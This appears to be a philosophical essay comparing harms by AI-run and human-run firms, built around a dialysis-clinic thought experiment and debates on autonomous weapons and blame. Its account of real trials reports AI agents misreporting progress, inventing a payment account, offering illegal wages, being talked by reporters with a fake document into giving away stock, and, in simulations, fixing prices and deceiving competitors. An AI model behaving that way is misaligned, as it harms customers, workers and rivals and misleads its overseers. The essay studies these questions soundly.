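# Harms by AI-run firms and by human-run firms: whether the difference matters morally

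## What an AI-run firm is, and how to compare identical harms

An AI-run firm is a company in which an AI system makes the business decisions without routine human approval, regardless of who owns the company. In a human-run firm, people make those decisions, even if they use software to do it. Since 2025, AI systems have managed a handful of small businesses, mostly as experiments. These include vending machines, a gift shop in San Francisco and a few online companies.

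Human-run firms have injured many people, often for mundane reasons such as saving money on staff. Suppose an AI-run firm did exactly what one of those firms did, to the same people and with the same results. On the equivalence view, identical harms are equally bad whoever or whatever runs the firm. On the distinctiveness view, a harm's moral character is different if an AI-run firm caused it. Harm here means a setback to someone's interests from any cause, including a natural one such as a flood.

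### The company and the people in it

The law treats a company as a person for many purposes. A company can own a building, sign contracts, employ staff, sue and be sued, and it continues to exist after its founders die. Lawyers call this legal personality. It keeps the company's property and debts separate from everyone else's, and does not imply that the company thinks or feels.

Limited liability is the rule that owners can normally lose only what they put into the company. The standard example is Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker who turned his business into a company in 1892 and kept nearly all the shares. The company soon failed and could not pay its suppliers. Its liquidator tried to make Salomon pay, but in 1897 the House of Lords refused because the debts belonged to the company. Owners can still be liable in some cases, for instance if they guaranteed a loan or personally committed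 a fraud. But injured people usually face the same limit as unpaid suppliers. If a company with $1 million in assets and no insurance does $20 million of damage, its victims share the $1 million. This already happens when people run the company, so complaints about limited liability in AI-run firms apply to human-run firms too.

Companies usually divide control among owners, directors and managers. Owners hold the shares, elect the directors and take the profits. Directors appoint and supervise the senior managers, and managers make the daily decisions about prices, suppliers and staff. In a corner shop, one person may fill all three roles. The law also expects directors to make a reasonable effort to know what the company is doing, and to make sure that news of serious risks reaches the board, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal for tying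 every AI agent to a registered legal person. Delaware, where most big American companies incorporate, requires every director of a corporation to be human, though it lets other kinds of business entity operate without a board.

An AI system can therefore take over all of a manager's work and still be neither an owner nor a director. The difference is easy to overlook. When Sherwood News interviewed Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco gift shop, Luna replied, "I own and operate Andon Market." Legally, Luna owned nothing, and a company called Andon Labs had signed the lease and employed the staff. Luna also accepted the title "de facto CEO", which was more accurate.

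### Degrees of AI control

In the least automated firms, software advises and managers decide. A clinic manager who reads a staffing forecast and then signs the rota works in a human-run firm. The boundary is less clear on gig-work platforms, where apps already hire, rate, pay and dismiss workers with no human manager involved (Davis 2026, *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*). The delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees. It is still human-run because people choose the app's goals, but a driver can lose the work without any person having looked at the case.

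With more control, an AI system manages the company while human directors or an active owner supervise it. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a current example. Skyfall, a San Francisco start-up, bought three small digital businesses and put a network of AI agents in charge of them, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. By Skyfall's own figures, one business has raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another is still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. Whether such a firm counts as AI-run depends on how many routine decisions need human approval. It does if a board only reviews the accounts four times a year, but not if a person must approve every purchase.

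Another case is a firm with an AI manager and a passive human owner, who collects the profits and could step in but never does. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have proposed an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. Its owners could be passive in this way. The share register and the contracts can be the same whether the owner is passive or active, and an owner can drift from watching closely to not watching at all without ever deciding to.

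Finally, a company might have no human in control. Davis quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki on how this could happen under American law, which makes it easy to set up an anonymous business entity. A founder creates the entity, binds it to follow a program's decisions, and withdraws. The entity keeps its rights to own property, make contracts, hire lawyers and spend money on political campaigns. The program exercises these rights, which LoPucki says makes them "effectively rights of the algorithm". Hoel and Aguirre describe a similar "machine corporation", or M-corp, an AI-run company with no person who can be imprisoned for its acts.

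### What the trials have shown

Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, which builds AI-run businesses to see how they fail. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company aims to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm.

Its first well-known trial was Project Vend, run with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In early 2025 the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and it lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, and for a while directed payments to an account it had made up. On 1 April it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer.

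Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports better results from the project's second phase. With newer models, better stock records and a second AI agent as chief executive, the business opened in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The AI chief executive deserves little of the credit, because it granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

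Two legal mistakes in that phase matter more for a study of harm than the accounts do. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. Employees caught both mistakes. Anthropic had also deliberately given Claudius no way to pay for anything without asking a person.

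The Wall Street Journal installed a version of the AI-run vending machine in its newsroom in mid-November 2025, and it lasted three weeks. The Journal's account, which To Vima republished, lists the business as "now bankrupt". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the AI, Claudius, started with $1,000 and was free to make purchases of up to $80. Reporters tried to persuade it to give away its stock. One of them produced a document "proving" that the firm existed to bring fun to the newspaper's staff, according to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*. Claudius gave away nearly everything, including a PlayStation 5.

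Andon Market, Luna's shop, is the most ambitious of these trials and the only one in which a person lost a job. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs took a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna picked the stock, set the opening hours and hired staff by telephone. The founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken $2,000 in sales, and that rent was about $7,500 a month. By September 2026 the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes a reporter's account of a visit.

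The dismissal came in August 2026. *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy that called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but had then lost track of it.

Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), summarising a report in Time magazine, describes what happened next. A member of Andon Labs' staff asked Luna to find the handbook. Luna noticed the lateness and advised a formal warning. The staff member replied that the worker had already had several warnings in person, and that he had questioned, in a remark to the worker, whether the job was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal. Andon Labs called its own input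 a "leading question". According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Luna was an AI manager under human directors. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's own name, describes dozens of small decisions a day, most of them made without human input, and a "Board" at Andon Labs to consult when something goes wrong. This makes it hard to accept what Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told a business audience that summer. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his claim that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. The firm was AI-run when it came to ordering tinned fish, but not, or not yet, when it came to ending someone's employment.

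HurumoAI often appears alongside these trials, but it belongs at the human end of the range because its founder, the journalist Evan Ratliff, was in charge. He started it in the summer of 2025, according to *All My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives* (2025), and told Scientific American that all its other co-founders and employees were AI agents. Tangermann, in *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos*, recounts that the agents reported made-up progress on development and user testing, and used up $30 of credits planning an office outing that Ratliff had suggested as a joke. After three months, they did have a working prototype of a web app.

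None of this tells us much about serious harm, because a shop that gives away its stock mainly hurts its owner. Andon Labs' simulations are more relevant. Blockworks reports that when Andon Labs set models from several developers to compete as vending businesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed price-fixing to its rivals and paid some of them to leave a market before raising its own prices there. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, formed cartels and deceived competitors about suppliers. No real customer paid those prices, but these are familiar corporate offences, and they came from models whose only job was to run a profitable business.

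The shopkeeping failures are also a poor guide to how well later models will run firms. They involved models from 2025 and early 2026, and Andon Labs now considers vending machines too easy to be worth testing. In June 2026, Petersson guessed that in about five years AI might be able to replace the people who run a health care company. He sells the technology and made the remark at a conference, but it is reason enough to consider the following example.

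### Two companies and forty patients

Dialysis machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Most patients need several sessions a week, and those who stop treatment generally die within weeks, so they can neither wait for a better clinic nor travel far to find one. Imagine two companies, each of which buys the only dialysis clinics in a region. People run one company and an AI system runs the other. Each staffs its clinics below the legal minimum and saves $6 million a year by doing so. The same 40 patients suffer the same injuries: the same infections, the same loss of blood when a needle slips out and no nurse is near enough to notice. (Since nobody can be injured twice over in this way, think of the two companies as two versions of one history.)

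These companies form a matched pair. They affect their victims in the same ways and differ only in whether people or an AI system runs the firm. Philosophers have long used such pairs to test whether a feature matters in itself. The best-known example is from James Rachels, who in 1975 imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. One drowns the child in the bath. The other comes in meaning to do the same, but sees the child slip and go under, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man no better than the first, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally in itself.

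The method has a known weakness. Shelly Kagan argued in 1988 that a feature can make no difference in one pair and a large difference in another, because features interact. In Rachels's story, both men are so wicked that we may not notice a smaller moral difference between them. The clinic comparison could mislead in the same way. Even if AI control makes no difference to how bad 40 injuries in one region are, it might matter where the same system runs every hospital in the country.

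The example must also stipulate that the patients in both regions are equally distressed. Some patients might suffer more on learning that no person had decided to do without the nurses, while others might suffer less because they had nobody to hate. Either reaction would be a further effect on the victims, so if it occurred in only one region, the two cases would no longer match. With distress held equal, the cases differ only in who or what was running the company, and the equivalence and distinctiveness views disagree about whether that difference matters morally.

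### Three questions about the clinics

People who say that the AI-run company's conduct would be worse may mean quite different things. One is a moral claim about this harm alone, that the 40 injuries are worse, or are a worse thing to have done to someone, because an AI system set the staffing levels.

Another question is political and concerns who holds power over whom. The patients depend entirely on whoever runs the only clinics they can reach, and would even if the clinics were excellent. In one region, that power belongs to managers who live in a particular place, can lose their jobs, and may one day need a hospital themselves. In the other, an AI system holds it, or perhaps the system's owner or the developer that can alter it. Someone might think the injuries equally bad in both regions and still refuse to live under the second arrangement.

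The practical question is whether the harm is harder to prevent or repair when an AI runs the firm. That depends on whether an inspector could have found the missing nurses in time, whether a court order would have changed the rota, and whether anyone has money to pay the patients. The AI-run firm may do worse on these tests, as people tend to assume, but the trials give at least one reason for doubt. Luna's conversations at Andon Market left a log, so Andon Labs could reconstruct the dismissal there prompt by prompt, including its own leading question. A human manager who eases somebody out over a few weeks of private talks leaves much less evidence. However, investigators might not get to see such a log if the company had something to hide.

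We need to keep these questions apart because an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another. If the AI-run company had no insurance and no reachable owner, the patients would go uncompensated, and most of us would find that outrageous. That is a reason to require insurance, but it doesn't show that the needle did more damage or that the same loss of blood was worse in itself. The two cases also no longer match if only one group of patients is compensated. To compare the injuries themselves, we have to suppose equal compensation and consider the likelihood of compensation separately.

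### One harm, or the practice of allowing it

Comparing two injuries also differs from comparing two policies. Suppose a licensed surgeon and an impostor botch the same operation in the same way. Their patients are equally badly off. Licensing still makes sense because of how often each kind of surgeon fails in other operations, who notices the failures, and what happens to the next patient.

The matched pair fixes what happened but leaves out how likely it was. AI managers might break staffing rules far more often than people do, or far less, and they might tend to break them together. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic warned that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. In the second phase, it found that the AI chief executive shared many of the blind spots of the AI shopkeeper it was supposed to supervise, which ran on the same underlying model. Such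 facts are relevant to whether a country should allow AI-run clinics, but they don't change the comparison between the two groups of 40 patients. A fair comparison of AI and human management also has to count the benefits, including any patients whom an AI manager would have protected and a human one would not.

Someone can therefore, without contradiction, accept the equivalence view about every single injury and want to ban AI-run clinics. They could also think that an injury from an AI-run firm is worse in itself but still allow such firms because they would injure fewer people.

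Some differences between the two kinds of firm must hold as long as an AI system is in charge, while others depend on the current state of law or technology. Luna's lost handbook is plainly the second kind, since a better memory would prevent it. Contracts can also protect staff. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff at Andon Market, so they have guaranteed pay and someone to sue, whatever Luna recommends.

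Other cases are in dispute. LoPucki thinks it "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate algorithmic control of companies, because American states compete for incorporation fees and an entity can easily move to a friendlier state. Davis quotes this with some alarm, but thinks company law could shut out non-human proprietors by requiring owners and directors to be known. If Davis is right, the untraceable AI-run firm is a product of lax registration rules. LoPucki's argument rests on competition between legislatures, not on anything specific to machines, so even if it is sound, legislatures created the obstacle and could in principle remove it together.

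One way to sort the cases is to suppose that the AI system still runs the clinics, but with a named owner, full insurance, inspectors who can read the logs, and a model that reliably retrieves the staffing rules. If a difference disappears under those conditions, it is a reason to create them, and perhaps to keep AI systems away from dialysis patients until they exist. It doesn't support the claim that harm from an AI-run firm is worse by its nature. For that claim to hold, some difference must remain after all the repairs, and the most likely candidate is the will of managers who knew about the patients and chose the $6 million.

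## Whether the same harm can be a different wrong

The managers of the human-run clinics knew that understaffing would probably hurt some patients, and they preferred to save $6 million. No person at the AI-run company made that choice. A short argument suggests that this makes no difference to how bad the injuries are:

1. How bad a harm is depends only on what happens to its victims.
2. In a matched pair, the same things happen to the victims.
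3. Therefore, the two harms are equally bad.

The second premise seems true, because we built the example to satisfy it. The first is more controversial, but there is a good case for it. Suppose an ambulance crew can reach only one of the two regions in time. It would be bizarre for the crew to ask who had drawn up the rota before deciding where to drive. The essay *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* raises a related worry about deontological ethics, the views on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. The worry is that if a moral distinction makes no difference to the person who suffers, it is unclear why it should matter so much to everyone else.

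Some people would still rather prevent a murder than an accident that kills just as many. They may reject the first premise, or they may want to stop murderers, which is reasonable and doesn't imply that murder victims lose more than accident victims.

The argument's conclusion is only about harm. A wrong requires an agent who violates what they owe to someone. Floods harm people without wronging them. A nurse who reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity, and never tells anyone, wrongs the neighbour even if the neighbour's interests don't suffer. Someone could therefore accept every step of the argument and still believe that one group of patients has a complaint the other lacks.

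### The principle about substrate

A defender of the equivalence view might try to close this gap by arguing that it doesn't matter what a decision-maker is made of. Bostrom (2001) wrote in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* that "substrate is morally irrelevant", where substrate means the material that a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later stated the idea more carefully in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, where they claim that two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have equal moral status, even if their substrates differ. They argue that denying this would be like racism, because substrate matters no more in itself than skin colour does.

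Moral status concerns how others may treat a being. Bostrom and Yudkowsky borrow the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition, on which something has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that we can have reasons to do or not do things to it for its own sake. A rock has no moral status, so we may crush it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky framed their principle to address whether we could ever owe a machine the same consideration. Schwitzgebel and Garza's *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* makes a parallel argument about our duties to artificial beings that differ from humans in no morally relevant respect.

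At the clinics, the victims are human, and the question is what kind of wrong, if any, the machine's conduct is. A principle about moral status does not directly answer that, since a newborn baby has full moral status but cannot wrong anybody.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle of substrate non-discrimination can be adapted to wrongdoers. If two agents have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and do the same thing, then they wrong their victims equally. This seems right, and it implies that an injury is no worse simply because the decision was made in a data centre. But the principle applies only if the two agents are alike in everything except substrate. In the matched pair, the patients' injuries are the same, but the manager may dread a call from the ward at night, while the AI system may have no experiences at all. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explicitly allow that difference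 to matter.

### What the patients could resent

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) explains why the decision-maker might matter. If someone accidentally treads on a person's hand while trying to help, the pain may be just as sharp as if the act were contemptuous, but the injured person won't resent it in the same way. Strawson thinks we care a great deal about whether other people's actions show goodwill, malice, contempt or indifference towards us. Resentment responds to that attitude, which philosophers now usually call the quality of the agent's will. Gratitude does too, so we feel grateful to people who meant to help us but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit us.

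Strawson adds that in some cases, such as deliberate rudeness, the injury lies mainly or entirely in the attitude itself. This is a problem for the equivalence argument. If being treated with contempt counts as something that happens to a patient, then more happened to the human managers' patients, and the second premise is false. If it doesn't count, the argument succeeds, but only because it covers blood loss and infections and leaves out contempt.

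On Strawson's account, the human-run company comes out worse because its patients have an extra complaint, which is that people who could have cared about them put $6 million first. This is so although people who find the AI-run clinic especially disturbing tend to point to its coldness.

Strawson separates two kinds of plea against resentment, and the difference matters here. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" excuse a particular injury, but leave the person as someone we can ordinarily resent. "He's only a child" exempts the person from resentment in general, at least for now. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him", and think about how to manage, treat or train the person.

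The objective attitude seems to suit an AI system that runs clinics. Patients could fear it, or demand that someone retrain it or switch it off, without resenting it. Still, Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco gift shop, could argue back much better than a small child could. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to respond appropriately when humans blame them. An AI manager that brought back the nurses after a patient complained would certainly be less like a flood. But a system can change its behaviour after being blamed without having shown contempt beforehand, just as a thermostat can change the heating after a complaint about the cold, once somebody turns the dial.

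The AI system therefore hurts the patients but does not disrespect them, unless it can hold the kind of attitudes towards them that Strawson had in mind. Other people may have disrespected them. An owner who tells an AI system to maximise profit at a dialysis clinic, and sets no minimum number of nurses, has shown how little the patients matter to him. In that case they have reason to resent his instructions, rather than the rota that resulted from them.

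### Right reasons and dignity

Most of the philosophical work on this question concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. The debate is useful because its best arguments don't depend on the weapons performing badly. Tasioulas's *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes how well a machine performs a task from the "inherent significance" of having a machine perform it.

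In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offered two objections that they thought better engineering could not remove. One is that moral judgement is not codifiable, meaning that nobody could reduce it to a complete list of rules. They assumed that a programmed machine would need such a list, and concluded that it could never exercise moral judgement. John Danaher replied in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) that a machine could learn from examples without anybody writing down the rules. Later technology supports his reply. Luna, for example, runs on a language model, and nobody wrote out a complete list of moral principles for it to apply.

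Their other objection would apply even if machines always reached the right answer. Imagine a soldier who hates an ethnic group and joins the army to kill its members, but who only ever shoots legitimate targets in a just war. Or imagine a sociopath who follows all the rules but feels no moral reason to. Purves and colleagues think there is something wrong with sending such people to fight, because they don't act for the right reasons. They think the same is true of using autonomous weapons, which in their view cannot act for moral reasons at all. They regard this as a strong reason against using such weapons in life-and-death decisions, though a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

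Philosophical Disquisitions gives an example in which a human soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier. If a human-run clinic injured more patients than an AI-run one, it would be equally hard to justify the extra injuries to those patients by saying that the clinic's managers could act for the right reasons.

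Applying the argument to the clinics raises a further problem. If the argument works, it also counts against an AI-run clinic that has plenty of nurses and injures nobody, because the AI system there would still be making life-and-death decisions without the right reasons. So it is an objection to putting the system in charge, and it doesn't show that the 40 injuries themselves are any worse.

The human managers also do badly by this standard. The right reason to staff a dialysis ward is that patients need nurses, and these managers acted to save money. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) makes a similar point about soldiers. Real troops are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, and the article argues that machines that cannot act for the wrong ones are morally preferable. Only an idealised army would be preferable to the machines. Purves and colleagues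 had anticipated something like this argument. They accept that some sociopaths will always get into an army, but think it much worse to adopt a policy of sending large numbers of them to war. That is a fair reply about policy, but it helps less with a single matched pair in which the people in charge were bad.

Other critics attack the argument more directly. Simpson (2024) argues in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* that it is unsound. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes a reply by Burri, who thinks that a machine can inflict almost exclusively permissible harm without being a sophisticated moral thinker. A conscientious commander can restrict its use to situations where it can recognise the conditions that make an attack permissible. Similarly, a clinic could let the AI system arrange the shifts but require a minimum number of nurses set by a person. This would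 have spared the patients in the example, whatever we think of the system's reasons.

The dignity objection is about how the target is treated. Many people find it degrading for a machine to decide that a human being should die, even if a human soldier would have made the same decision. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit that critics have struggled to explain why, and ask whether the worry is any different from worries about long-distance weapons that people control. They propose that there is a kind of contract between soldiers. Combatants on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only with respect to other human agents, who can understand what a life is worth. On this view, sending a machine breaks the contract and so disrespects the enemy.

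This may be right about soldiers, but it doesn't apply to dialysis patients, who haven't agreed to let either human managers or an AI system injure them. An AI-run company that injures them therefore doesn't exceed any permission that a human-run company has.

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow thinks that the case for allowing autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but he still defends the sense that something is wrong with it. Duncan MacIntosh is much less sympathetic to the idea that using robots violates dignity. He argues that people who apply the law are biased and easily tired, whereas we could build robots to apply it without bias, which would perfect the rule of law. His argument depends on building the robots well, but it suggests that dignity isn't always a reason to prefer a human decision-maker, since a patient might find a fair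 machine more respectful than a prejudiced manager.

Another response is that robots cannot do wrong because they are not moral agents, as Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue in their chapter "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing". Semler (2025) traces this to their view that robots lack phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. According to the summary in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, the chapter concludes that an ethics for robots should therefore be consequentialist, meaning that it should consider only results. It does not follow that people, who are moral agents, may build robots that follow such an ethics.

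On this view, the AI system does not wrong the patients, and we should compare only the outcomes, which are equal. Any further complaint the patients have is against the people who installed the system. The harms are therefore equal, as the equivalence view holds, but the two sets of patients have not suffered the same wrong from whoever was running the clinic.

### "Autonomised harming"

*Autonomised harming* (Eggert 2023, Philosophical Studies) is the fullest attempt to work out whether machines belong in a moral category of their own. Harming is "autonomised" when an algorithm, not a person, decides whether to harm and whom. Eggert discusses self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which each do one kind of task, and sets more general AI aside. Most of the paper's puzzles still apply to AI managers.

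The central puzzle is whether anyone has violated a pedestrian's rights when a self-driving car kills the pedestrian and no human has breached a duty. We usually think that violating someone's right means breaching a duty to them. Existing AI systems cannot tell right from wrong in the way duties seem to require, yet they act with considerable independence from the people who made them.

One answer is that the pedestrian had bad luck, like someone struck by lightning. Eggert finds this unsatisfying, and so would the patients, who had a right not to be harmed and expect compensation for more than misfortune. But Eggert also accepts that the car is not much like a reckless driver.

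Another answer draws on Judith Thomson's view that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. This would explain why the victims have a strong claim to compensation. Jeff McMahan's standard objection is that a falling boulder cannot be subject to a moral constraint, and therefore cannot violate a right. Eggert thinks that meeting this objection would probably require a new kind of moral agency for machines that can violate duties but cannot meaningfully fulfil them. That seems a lot to assume in order to explain compensation, particularly as people often owe compensation without having done anything wrong.

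Or we could design AI systems to behave as though they had duties. Eggert calls this the Moral Room, after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who produces good Chinese sentences by following a rulebook without understanding any of them. But acting as though one had a duty is not the same as having one. Eggert argues that moral agents need "moral receptiveness", which means they can see that a situation has moral features, reason about them, and want to get the answer right. This matters a great deal when a judge sentences a criminal, and not at all when a machine sorts recycling. Drawing up a rota seems closer to sorting recycling, but it becomes more like sentencing when the budget runs out.

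Eggert then gives reasons why machines might need different moral principles. We are usually allowed to give our own lives some priority, but a government that regulates self-driving cars must treat everyone's life as equally valuable. So perhaps a driver may swerve to save himself even though nobody may program his car to do the same. Human soldiers who kill innocent people may also have excuses, such as fear or ignorance, that a robot cannot have. Eggert concludes that the rules for robots should be considerably stricter.

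The argument about self-driving cars is the better one, because an excuse only gives us reason not to blame someone for a wrong act and doesn't make the act permissible. If a terrified soldier and a robot both shoot a civilian, the same rule may forbid both shootings, even though only the soldier has an excuse. But even if the argument about cars succeeds, it doesn't show that the two clinics commit different wrongs. Managers may be entitled to save their own lives before a stranger's, but they aren't entitled to save their company money by leaving patients with fewer nurses than the law requires.

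Eggert also suggests that "autonomising" might be a distinct way of acting, alongside doing harm and allowing it. It would carry the moral weight of doing harm while preserving the difference between what we do and what happens. This captures something about an owner who hands a clinic to an AI system. He has done more than fail to prevent the injuries, but he didn't cut the nursing staff himself. Eggert considers the obvious reply that we need no new concepts because people design algorithms, and answers that knowing who built a system, or who must answer for it, doesn't tell us which principles the system should follow. That is true, but we already have ways to think about an owner who appoints a reckless human manager, and it isn't clear why they would fail for an owner who installs a reckless AI system. A defender of existing concepts could say that anyone who wants a separate category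 presumably has to explain why they would.

If wrongness depends partly on the agent, an act that is wrong for a person might be permissible for a machine. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, even if his death would save five others. If this is wrong partly because the person who pushes him treats him as a means, a robot's push would lack that feature. The push might then be permissible, and people might be able to get round morality by leaving such acts to robots. Eggert calls this the problem of "perverting permissibility" and suggests that the solution may be to give machines rules based on the potential victims' rights, such as never killing civilians. This is attractive in the case of the clinics, because a company shouldn't be able to make understaffing acceptable by giving the rota to something that can't do wrong.

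We may also need to know why a system did what it did. Eggert contrasts a bomber who attacks a weapons factory, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die, with one who attacks civilians to spread terror. An AI system might leave a hospital ward short-staffed to save wages, or to drive away the patients who cost the most to treat. The rota would look the same in both cases, but the second would be much more sinister if a person had done it. Eggert leaves open whether we can say the same of a system that has objectives but perhaps no intentions.

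Eggert is most definite that we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who are capable of wanting to do the right thing, for the same reason that we wouldn't appoint psychopaths as judges. Handing such decisions to AI may therefore be a wrong of its own. But Eggert doesn't think this settles whether to use AI. Eggert holds that a world in which someone can put wrongs right is better than one in which nobody can, other things being equal, but that it would be "fetishistic" to prefer a world with more harm just so that there are wrongdoers who can compensate for it.

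### Neglect and routine

People in companies and other large institutions rarely look at victims and decide to hurt them, though the discussion so far makes the human-run firm sound like that. Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in England lay in soiled sheets and went without help to eat or drink. A public inquiry found that the board had focused on its finances and national targets at the expense of acceptable care. The hospital belonged to a public trust, not a company, but its patients suffered from the same kind of decision as the patients in the example, and there is no reason to think that anyone on the board wished them ill.

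An organisation can make it hard to find any attitude towards the victims. One department sets a savings target, another turns it into a number of staff posts, and a ward manager fills in the rota with whoever is left. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that bureaucrats already avoid blame by following procedures that spread responsibility widely, and that an expert system might help them avoid it even more effectively. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article about autonomous weapons and systematic killing, quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who had a similar fear that modern people could be used "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they could not imagine. If that describes the staff of the human-run company, the AI-run company has only replaced some people who already could not imagine the harm they were helping to cause.

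This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human control guarantees human concern. But it proves less than it seems to, because Strawson said that we resent indifference as well as malice. A manager who signs a rota without asking whether it is safe may feel nothing about the patients, and they would resent him for that, because he was in a position to ask and owed it to them to do so. Neglect by someone who ought to have paid attention is still a wrong. The moral difference between the two companies disappears only if everyone at the human-run firm took reasonable care and the injuries happened anyway, or if nobody there was in a position to know.

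### Changing the cause

We can separate these ideas by keeping the 40 patients and their injuries the same and changing only the cause. The ambulance crew would have the same reason to hurry in each case.

A malicious manager with a grudge against the town removes nurses to make its patients suffer. A careless manager approves an identical rota without checking how many nurses a dialysis ward needs. Each was capable of caring about the patients, so the comparison isolates ill will. Most of us would say that the malicious manager did something worse, even though patients lost no more blood in that case. The managers in the original example fall in between, since they didn't want anyone to suffer but knew the risk.

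An indifferent AI system is harder to classify. Suppose that it correctly predicts the infections and cuts the nurses because they cost more than the likely fines. It is better compared with a manager who read the same forecast and made the same calculation than with the careless manager, who also had no grudge but never saw a forecast. The system and this better-informed manager had the same information, so the remaining difference is the capacity to care. If the system cannot have any regard for patients, it hasn't failed to show them the regard it owed, whereas the manager has. On Strawson's account, the manager's decision is therefore the greater wrong, although the system's decision was no less dangerous. If the system can have such regard, the two decisions may be equally wrong.

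Suppose that the rota comes from a faulty machine, an old scheduling program with a bug that deletes every third nurse. According to the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), autonomous weapons cannot commit war crimes and "can only malfunction or make mistakes". That describes the scheduling program but not the indifferent AI system, which worked exactly as its owner had set it up. The difference is that only the AI system pursues a goal. If an inspector made the company restore the nurses, the indifferent system might look for savings in the cleaning budget, whereas the bug would go on deleting nurses. The system's goal can also be traced to people, because such machines, in the same article's words, "inherit their goals from us". An owner who chose profit as the only goal has revealed more about his attitude to patients than an owner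 who bought a program with a bug.

In the last case, a flood closes the roads and the nurses can't get to work. Neither the flood nor the faulty program has goals or attitudes, so the two cases differ in whether anybody owed the patients something earlier. Somebody wrote the program and somebody else bought it, and either of them could have tested it. Purves and colleagues acknowledge that asking what a driverless car should do can seem as confused as asking what an avalanche should do, and that it may be more precise to ask what the car's programmers should have designed. A flood has no programmers, but if the company had put its clinic on a flood plain to save on rent, the patients could resent the company for that choice.

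## Whether the firm itself can be to blame

People often blame a company without having any particular employee in mind. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the operating company had been extremely sloppy about safety, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. *Group Responsibility*, by the philosopher Christian List (2019), takes this example from Philip Pettit. It looks like a responsibility gap, a case where blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions for it. Blaming the ferry company itself would close the gap.

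But wanting someone to blame doesn't mean that anyone is to blame. List imagines a freak crowd crush in a town centre that injures people even though the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved reasonably. It would be silly to blame the crowd. Before we blame a company, we need to know what kind of thing can sensibly be blamed.

### What blame requires

On Pettit's account, which List largely follows, an agent can be to blame only if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Judging the options requires a grasp of right and wrong and reasonable access to the facts. A dog that bites a postman cannot make moral judgements. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because someone falsified the chart lacks the facts, and a sleepwalker lacks control. An agent that meets the conditions is not necessarily to blame, since it may behave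 well or have an excuse.

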